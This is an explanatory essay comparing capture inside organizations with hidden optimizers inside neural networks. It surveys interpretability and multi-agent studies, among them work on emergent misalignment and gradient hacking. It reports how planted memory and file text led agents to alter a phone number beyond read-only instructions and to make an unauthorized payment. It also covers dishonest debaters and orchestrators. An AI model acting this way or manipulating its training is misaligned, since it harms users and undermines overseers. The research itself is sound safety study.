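Suppose the directors valued the company at 60 with Altman in charge, at 80 without him if the staff stayed, and at 5 if the staff left. If $q$ is the chance of the staff leaving, dismissing him is worthwhile only when

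$$80(1-q) + 5q > 60,$$

or when $q$ is below about 27%. By the time most of the staff had signed, the directors could hardly think it was that low. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The right to decide was not in dispute. What the directors lacked was a workforce that would carry on under their decision, and a default outcome they could accept if it would not.

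### What would count as proof

Famous cases can make capture look common, and a suggestive story can make it look proven in a single case. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares this to a murder inquiry. A son who quarreled bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered is a reasonable suspect, but the quarrel alone isn't enough to convict him.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to grow more sympathetic to the railroads with age. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted, though later writers often quoted it as proof that the railroads had captured the commission.

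Their own definition is demanding. As quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, it requires regulation to repeatedly favor the industry over the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Since people disagree about the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to judge it is by the laws Congress has passed. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, notes that he distinguishes capture of the law itself from capture of the agency that applies it.

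Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board meets part of this standard. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none. This probably raised fares, since airlines that flew only within California, outside the board's control, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines over similar distances.

It is less clear that the board acted against the public interest if it is judged by the law. The 1938 act that created it called for a financially sound airline industry, with only as much competition as sound development required. The board could have believed it was doing what Congress had asked when it kept new airlines out. If there was capture, the airlines may have captured the law rather than the board.

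The airlines' influence on the board is also hard to establish. They supported regulation in 1938 and later opposed applications from newcomers, so they clearly wanted newcomers kept out. But a board that sincerely feared ruinous competition could have rejected the same 79 applicants without pressure from the airlines. Decisions in which the airlines' wishes conflicted with the board's own policy would be better evidence. If the board regularly sided with the airlines in those cases, its fear of competition would no longer explain the record.

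## What has been found inside trained networks

A neural network is easier to investigate than a regulatory board because a researcher can change one part and rerun the network on the same input. Such experiments have begun to show whether trained networks contain parts that plan, how small a change can redirect a whole network, and how the rest of the network is affected.

### Parts that plan

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that nobody will find a separate search module inside a typical network, because there is too little room. Tree search, for example, repeats the same step many times. A network that passes its input through each layer once cannot reuse a layer, so it would need a new copy of the step in every layer used for search. A 15-layer network could take only about 15 steps, and the post expects it to perform better if its layers contain heuristics instead.

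The post makes several testable predictions. Networks trained to play chess, solve mazes or pack a knapsack should not rediscover the textbook algorithms. A language model should use different machinery for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. The post adds that its arguments would need rethinking for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. A commenter objected that a layer can do many things at once, so a copy of a general search step in every layer might be worth having if the step helped with enough tasks.

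*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a hand-written search program. The researchers examined only the network, which picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what information it stored at each square.

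The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White checkmates with a rook. To find out whether the rook's move affected the choice of the knight's move, they also ran the network on a slightly altered position, for example with a piece added or removed. They then copied the activations for one square from that run into the run on the original position. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the probability of the correct first move fell by an average amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential one produced a drop equivalent to only 50% to about 37%.

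Part of this information travels along a single connection in an attention head, a component that passes information between squares. The connection runs from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting it often did much more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

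Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they chose positions where look-ahead was likely to help. Cruz later found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025).

The post's forecast for chess therefore looks about half right. Leela does more explicit look-ahead than refined heuristics would, but nobody has found a clearly organized tree search in it. The look-ahead machinery is also spread out, and includes 78 attention heads that Jenner and colleagues found following the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. These heads are scattered fairly evenly through the layers and probably have simpler uses as well.

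Planning is easier to see in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each move.

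For each square, the probes could read the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. Together these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a wall blocked the first attempt. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations on the short route to encode "never go here", and usually made another change at the start of the long route to steer the agent onto it. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

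| Layer altered | Agent takes the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network stores information in 96 channels, each a map of the board. A high value on a square in one channel might mean that a box there will go right. Some weights extend a route by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

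Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by about 11%. The larger number of planning channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share solved by 41%.

This is much closer to a textbook algorithm than the post predicted, but the network is recurrent, so it falls under the post's exception. The network also doesn't resemble a small planning staff in a large bureaucracy, because most of its channels take part in planning.

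The evidence from language models is patchier. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the openly available Qwen-3 models. They count a model as planning only if it internally represents a future word and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant".

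The version with 14 billion weights usually chose correctly between "a" and "an". When the researchers switched off its internal features for the coming word, it became less likely to write "an". Multiplying those features by five helped on examples where models had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tended to choose anyway.

On rhyming couplets, the larger models often selected a rhyme in advance but seldom built the rest of the line toward it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks, which agrees with the post. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that a model may not use a plan that can be read from its activations. Only Gemma-3-27B formed a planning site that affected its output. Since planning in Qwen-3 increased with model size, these results may understate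 what the largest current models do.

### Small changes with large effects

Language models have places where a small change affects behavior on many subjects. A planner that made up only a small part of a network could therefore matter a great deal if it could influence one of those places.

One kind is a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how it works. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and then to suppress it. They average the activations in each case and subtract:

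$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{suppressed}} .$$

If one of the numbers averages 5 when the model shows the trait and 1 when it suppresses it, the corresponding entry in $v$ is 4. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations $h$ as it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use persona vectors to monitor a model's character. These vectors come from ordinary training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they keep changing throughout a model's initial training on text, though most of the change happens early.

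Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model on thousands of examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

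Turner and colleagues then found, also in 2025, that a very small component is enough to cause it. They left the model's original weights alone and trained a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights $W$ to

$$W' = W + s\,b\,a^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers and $s$ is a fixed scale. For an input $x$, the adapter measures one quantity, $a \cdot x$, and adds that much of the fixed pattern $b$ to the output. If the table had 5,120 rows and columns, it would contain about 26 million weights, but the adapter would have only 10,240 numbers to learn.

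Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice, but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even after more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A small component can therefore have a broad effect, but measurements of how easily that effect can be induced or reversed may partly reflect the length of the training answers.

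*Where is the Mind?* suggests why such a small change can have such a large effect. If $b$ points along an existing persona direction, the adapter only has to activate patterns of behavior already in the weights, rather than teach the model new ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a similar idea on a model before it had any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and for each of four subjects Nadaf kept the four main directions in which they differed between the two prompts. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would have.

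After normal training on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These figures come from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment does not show that developers could block the broad effect while keeping a narrow lesson they wanted.

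In all this work, a researcher or the training data determines the direction. A persona vector is a fixed list of numbers and performs no search, and a rank-1 adapter adds the same pattern $b$ regardless of its effects. These networks are like a company whose staff obey any memo on head-office letterhead. An ambitious department could gain a lot of influence with that letterhead, but the staff's obedience is not evidence that any department has it.

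An embedded optimizer would need a connection that carried its signal to such a direction when doing so served the optimizer's objective. Training would build this connection only if it tended to lower the loss.

### How the rest of the network reacts

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another partly compensated, so the damage often did less harm than expected. This happened even in models that had not been trained with parts missing. They also found that some late layers lower the score of whichever next word currently ranks highest.

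Self-repair makes a part's importance harder to measure. Switching off a part that sets the direction of the output may change little if a later layer can take over its work. But a network that compensates for a missing part won't necessarily counteract one that is present and sending an unwanted signal.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something closer to resistance in undamaged models. In most modern language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that later layers use. The researchers compared the directions of these additions on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In five of the seven model families they studied, neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

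When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The opposition was selective, however. Suppose a layer adds a small extra signal $\Delta$, and the next layer responds by adding $\lambda\Delta$. What remains is

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\Delta .$$

For many of the most important directions, $\lambda$ was close to −1, so almost none of the signal remained. For a smaller group, $\lambda$ was around 0.5, so the signal grew by half.

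Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several interpretations and the next uses the context to reject the wrong ones. At the digits "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might propose hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. They did not test this explanation directly. They also suggest that this correction may explain why earlier researchers had to raise some features to as much as ten times their highest normal level to steer a model. Suppose the next layer could cancel up to 2 units of a signal. It would erase a signal of 2 but only reduce a signal of 10 to 8.

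A network might correct an embedded optimizer's signal less than it corrects a researcher's injection. In one model whose training the team could follow, correction was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it develops while the rest of the network is also forming. If an optimizer's signal helped during training, the next layer would probably have learned to leave it uncorrected, whereas a researcher's sudden injection was not present during training.

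Self-repair can also preserve an unwanted influence. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a trained network's weights to remove misalignment, and all failed. In one case, about 97% of the signal that carried the misalignment formed again in the directions the edit had cleared.

The most direct evidence on whether a planner inside a network determines the network's output comes from Leela. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer directly into the stage that chooses a move, to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In some puzzles, the winning move appeared at a middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move. Using criteria much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

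Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Information about the third move was in its usual place and still affected the output. But 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. In 97% of them, a separate part of the network that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move higher.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers were favoring safe play. When they adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had missed before, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved.

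The network had learned to imitate the choices of a search program. When the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its weight, so the network was not trained to make these mistakes. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. In these puzzles, habit overrode look-ahead when the two disagreed, much as voters who share even a slight bias can outvote a determined bloc. Look-ahead often determines the move too, as the puzzles that Leela solves show.

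### An optimizer that steers against its training

No published experiment appears to show a part with its own objective directing a mostly heuristic network against the base objective. In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead favored the move that training would have rewarded, but the heuristics counteracted it.

The Sokoban player comes closer in one respect, because its internal values differ slightly from its reward. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls it an agentic mesa-optimizer. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but the values it gives to possible routes do not depend on their length. It normally takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. However, the mismatch is harmless in ordinary play, and the planner makes up too much of the network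 to count as a small unit.

Emergent misalignment produces much worse behavior. The base objective in the training that causes it is to imitate bad advice, and the model generalizes this to other subjects, so the behavior doesn't require a part of the network that works against training.

To demonstrate the missing case, researchers would have to find a part that ranks options by some objective, and situations where that objective and the base objective favor different outputs. They would then change the part's objective and see whether the network's behavior changed accordingly. Sandmann and colleagues could recognize a conflict because each puzzle had one known winning move, but a hidden goal in a language model might affect many ordinary suggestions without any single word revealing it. Hanna and Ameisen propose working backward from broader actions, such as a refusal or a recommendation,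 but note that few researchers have tried this.

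## Where the comparison breaks

No one has demonstrated an embedded optimizer steering a trained network, so the argument that this could happen still relies on the analogy with organizations. How well the analogy holds depends on how a part of a network differs from a member of an organization. Some differences make steering harder inside a network, and others make it easier.

### What makes steering harder

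A company that discovers its planning staff has misled it usually fixes only part of the problem. It may replace the head of the staff while other departments keep using the staff's figures. Training adjusts the whole network at once. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) uses this fact to argue against gradient hackers, hypothetical parts of a network that manipulate training to serve their own objective. Suppose a part H causes another part X to give wrong answers. Gradient descent then changes H's internal workings, the connections into H, the connections from H to X, X's internal workings, and X's connections to the output, all in directions that reduce the error.

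If each of these five changes cut H's influence by a tenth at every step, and their effects multiplied, 59% of the influence would remain after one step and 0.5% after ten. With only one of the five changes, 35% would remain after ten steps.

H also cannot bargain. Gradient descent is unaffected by how useful H was in the past and depends only on the effect of very small changes, so a threat of large losses later has no influence on it. Crozier's maintenance workers relied on that kind of threat.

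The post bases its view partly on failed attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand, and acknowledges that the failures may reflect a lack of creativity. It also lists features of real training that weaken its argument. For example, engineers often cap the size of each update. If the cap let a weight change by only 0.01 per step, reducing a weight from 100 to zero would take 10,000 steps. The argument is also weaker when a model's outputs affect its later training data, as they do in learning by trial and error. The argument covers only influence that raises the training loss, so it does not apply to an embedded optimizer whose signal helps on every training example.

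Unlike an employee, a part of a network has no income or career, and any objective it has came from training. It therefore lacks most of the ordinary reasons for a unit's goals to differ from its organization's.

Some restraints on people in organizations also don't carry over to optimizers inside neural networks. The prospect of dismissal, which may deter an official, cannot deter an optimizer that has no representation of being removed. In the discussion of *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a commenter argued that people will delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motivations rather than by drawing up contracts with them. If training gets those motivations wrong, there may be no contract to fall back on.

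A planning staff has an office, a budget and a list of members, but an optimizer embedded in a neural network may have no clear boundary, because the same weights can serve several purposes and the weights for one purpose can be spread across many layers. Whenever training adjusts shared weights to improve an unrelated heuristic, it also changes the optimizer, which makes a separate objective harder to maintain. But the lack of a boundary also makes the optimizer hard to remove. A company can close its planning office, whereas an engineer who erases shared weights will damage the heuristics that use them.

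A single pass through a network leaves little room for strategy. Layer 10 can affect layer 11, but it has already run by the time layer 11 responds, so it can't adjust within that pass. That rules out the persistence Cohen and March recommended, and any series of proposals that depends on how earlier votes went. Language models partly escape this limit because they produce one word or fragment at a time, and each becomes input to the next pass. An answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 1,000 passes, and a signal in one pass can affect later ones by changing the text.

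### What makes steering easier

In Manchuria in 1928, a Japanese staff officer blocked an order he did not understand, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to resign. A heuristic can do neither, and it cannot report what it has seen. Later layers do cancel some of what earlier layers add, but this is also a learned response, and it does not depend on working out what the signal is for.

A heuristic also responds more dependably than a person. If a plan needs five clerks to act in turn, and each follows 80% of their instructions, the plan will succeed only about 33% of the time. A network with fixed weights computes essentially the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a chain of five heuristics that worked once on an input will work on it again. But a signal that redirects the network in one context may have no effect in another.

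A faction that takes over one company has to start again at the next, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a network with identical weights. Whatever steers one copy would steer all of them in the same circumstances. If those circumstances arise in one in a million conversations, and the copies handle 100 million a day, the steering would happen about 100 times a day.

Copying also helps investigators. They can test a copy in situations that have never occurred, which nobody could do with the German General Staff. But these tests have limits. MIRI's *Subsystem Alignment* considers programs that are supposed to print only 1s. Some will print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any computable function, so no practical number of 1s can rule out a later 0 in every case. A network that runs a single pass has no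 memory of earlier runs, so it cannot wait in this way, but it could respond to a cue that never came up in testing.

### Five mechanisms in three kinds of system

How much these differences matter depends on how the AI system runs. The table lists the main conditions each organizational mechanism needed and how far they seem to hold in three kinds of system.

| Mechanism and conditions | Single pass through a network | Long-running agent with memory and tools | System of many AI agents |
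|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge: others rely on the signal and cannot easily check it | Partly: late layers have few steps left for checking | Partly: summaries may replace the original record | Largely: each agent sees text that others do not |
| Choice of options: few rivals, little time, a bad default | Barely: the network scores all outputs together | Partly: an early plan can narrow later choices | Largely, for an agent that coordinates the rest |
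| Indifferent majority: no shared leaning and no larger rival group | Sometimes, on unfamiliar inputs | Barely: every step uses the same weights | Sometimes: agents may yield to others, but copies share biases |
| Acting first: the act comes before any check, binds the whole and is costly to reverse | No | Yes, if the tools allow it | Yes, if the tools allow it |
| Appointments: posts fill other posts, keep their powers and go to reliable supporters | No | Barely: an agent can leave instructions for its later steps | Partly: some agents can select or instruct others |

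Within a single pass, private knowledge is the most plausible of the five. A late layer cannot redo a calculation that took ten earlier layers, so it may have to rely on the result. But in most language models it also receives the running sum of everything earlier layers have added, so less is hidden from it than Moltke could hide from the Kaiser. Control over options is weak because the network scores every possible next word or move together, and a late layer can raise a score that earlier layers left low. The fixed number of layers acts as a deadline, but late layers can reject an early suggestion without causing a bad default.

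As with Penrose's voters, a weak signal is most likely to decide the outcome when the heuristics don't all favor the same output, which happens mostly on unfamiliar inputs. Nothing outside the network changes until the forward pass ends, so no part can act first and leave the others to deal with the result. The weights are also fixed during the pass, so no part can select or replace other parts, as a small unit in an organization can when it controls appointments.

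An agent runs the same network many times during a task and uses tools such as a web browser or an email account between passes, which makes it possible for one step to act first. Once an early step has sent an email or deleted a file, every later step has to start from there. An early step may also write a plan with two options, and later steps may never consider a third, especially if time is short.

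Private knowledge becomes more useful when an agent replaces a long record with a short summary. But a single agent still has an advantage over a group. As Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, all its steps can draw on one continuous memory, while a group has to compress what its members know into messages.

The comparison is generally closer for an agent than for a single pass through the network, but this is not true of the indifferent majority. An agent's steps all use the same weights, so they are more like one voter asked repeatedly than a group of independent voters. An agent can leave notes that affect its later steps, as appointments affect an organization's later decisions, but the notes do not change the weights. They might do so indirectly if developers later train the model on the agent's work.

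### One faulty agent among several

Groups of AI agents are the closest match to organizations, partly because their designers often copy organizations. MetaGPT, for example, gives its agents roles such as product manager and engineer. But each unit in such a group is a whole model, so experiments on groups show how agents respond to a bad agent in the group and provide little evidence about a part inside one network.

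In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages, and they did not tell the other agents. The systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long superseded, for programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text. Some systems were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next. Others were flat, with the agents talking as equals, or hierarchical, with a higher-level agent, such as the judge of a debate, weighing what the others said.

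The hierarchical systems coped best, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the same answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages instead of tampering with agents, and analyzed 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect.

| Structure | Fall in performance with one faulty agent | Tasks completed despite a faulty message |
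|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |

(Huang and colleagues' conclusion gives larger falls for the hierarchical systems, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them first.)

The two studies agree more closely than the table suggests. In the message experiments, the flat system had a second path that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. The supervisor in the hierarchical system depended on the one message that the researchers had tampered with. In both studies, a decision-maker with a source that the fault had not reached protected the group, and this mattered more than what the structure was called. Such a source also limits a staff with private knowledge.

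Omissions were particularly hard to notice. When a message was missing some of its evidence, 76% of the resulting failures showed no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26% when the content had been altered. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* adds that checking may become even harder for a supervisor if models come to reason in their internal activations instead of written text.

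An agent's position matters too. MetaGPT solved 26.8% of the programming problems with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager, who hands out the work. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap after planting a false claim in two systems, each with one coordinator and several workers. The claim infected the whole system when it started with the coordinator, but when it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other.

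Xie and colleagues also model how a claim spreads. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent who holds the claim passes it to a given neighbor in one round, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent who holds it drops it. A rare claim tends to spread if

$$\beta\,\rho > \delta,$$

where $\rho$ measures how densely the agents are connected. For ten agents who all talk to one another, $\rho$ is 9. For a coordinator and nine workers who talk only to the coordinator, it is 3. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.3, the claim spreads in the first group (0.45 against 0.3) and dies out in the second (0.15 against 0.3). In the experiments, though, the estimated $\delta$ was never above 0.025. Agents almost never gave up the claim once they had adopted it, so it spread under every arrangement.

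In one linear system, a bare false claim corrupted the answers to 3.3% of general-knowledge questions, but the same kind of claim corrupted 95% when it was framed as company policy or an administrator's decision. This resembles a staff that obeys any memo on head-office letterhead.

Debates among agents test whether a bloc can move the rest. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents discussed a question before an orchestrator, the agent that runs the debate, gave the final answer. With GPT-4o, one dishonest debater turned 14.8% of right answers into wrong ones. Three dishonest debaters turned 28.3% when they pushed the same wrong answer, but only 11.3% when each chose its own. As in Penrose's model, voting together helps. But even a bloc of three, a majority of the debaters, usually failed because the orchestrator weighed the evidence instead of just counting votes. With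 GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, such a bloc changed 3.3% of right answers. A dishonest orchestrator changed all of them, as expected, since it was instructed to ignore the debate and return a particular wrong answer.

At most 3.3% of the honest debaters who started out right changed their minds. Models give way more often when everyone else disagrees with them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 open-weight models, unanimous wrong peers made a model abandon its right answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked it to recall a fact. With all six remedies tested there, the better a model resisted wrong peers, the less it learned from right ones. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports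 that a deciding agent's accuracy fell faster as more of its five peers turned against it. A small bloc therefore has less power over these agents than over Penrose's coin-tossers.

Agents with tools can also act before anyone checks them. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which an orchestrator told one agent only to read a list of contacts. The agent followed a corrupted memory and changed a phone number before reporting back. A second agent then read the altered file and flagged the number as odd, but the orchestrator kept the first agent's version and never restored the file. Liu and colleagues describe a debate that led to an unauthorized payment. The task was to update an address, but text planted in a shared file led the agents to an unrelated bill. Two of the five agents favored paying it before the debate, all five favored paying it afterward, and the orchestrator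 sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the bill but changed only the address.

Researchers have paid less attention to appointments. Huang and colleagues studied one system, AgentVerse, that recruits agents as it needs them, but they made its problem-solver faulty and did not alter the recruiting. A faction of agents might at least be able to recognize its own members. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites research in which models agreed more often with peers that shared their assigned persona, and adopted wrong answers more readily from sources similar to themselves.

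Checks can undo much of the damage. Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent in one linear system cut the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector to correct messages brought the share back to 75.0%. Kim and colleagues found that unchecked agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding agents and connections also helps when failures are random, but the random answers in that experiment did not all push the same way, whereas a bloc's would.

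### Limits on a part's goals and outputs

If designers could limit what a part tries to do, or what it can affect, they might not need to worry about its leverage. Two comments on Demski and Garrabrant's essay make similar arguments.

Rohin Shah argued that a subgoal can come with limits on time, actions and strategies. He suggested that he may judge an unfamiliar way of improving a blog post by his overall goals, not just by whether it would make the post better. A planning staff that worked this way would refer any unusual idea to its superiors.

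The best reply to Shah's objection is in the essay itself. It allows that people may be able to align the parts they design and the subgoals that an AI explicitly sets up, but it treats parts found by search as the greater concern. Nobody writes a time limit into those parts, and training favors a limit only if it lowers the loss. Shah could answer that training will often produce limited parts anyway, because most heuristics are already limited and anything that runs within a single pass must stop when the pass ends. His objection refutes the idea that every subgoal creates a rival, but it leaves open whether training sometimes finds a part with wider aims.

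Designers of agent systems can set the limits themselves, but a limit set only by instruction depends on the agent following it. The agent that changed the phone number had been told only to read. Without write permission in the software, it could not have made the change even if it ignored the instruction.

The commenter nostalgebraist focused more on a subsystem's output than on its aims, using the example of a model that only picks which items to show a user. A designer can restrict a subsystem's output from outside and control what that output affects. David Manheim replied that the problem starts earlier, because designers cannot give a subsystem their whole goal, however clever or simple the subsystem is. That explains why the subsystem's choices might be wrong, but not why they would do much damage when its output is restricted.

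A better reply is that the harm depends on what responds to the channel. Choosing 10 items out of 100 allows about 17 trillion different selections, and a system that makes such a choice for someone every day may influence what that person believes, though probably not if the items are screws in an online shop. Even the narrowest channel can allow harm when the response is large. An adviser who can say only yes or no may decide whether a project goes ahead, and an adapter that passes along a single number can make a language model misbehave on many subjects. nostalgebraist's argument works for an engineer who chooses both the output and what it connects to. In a trained network, training sets the width of the channel and the strength of the response together, without anyone choosing them.
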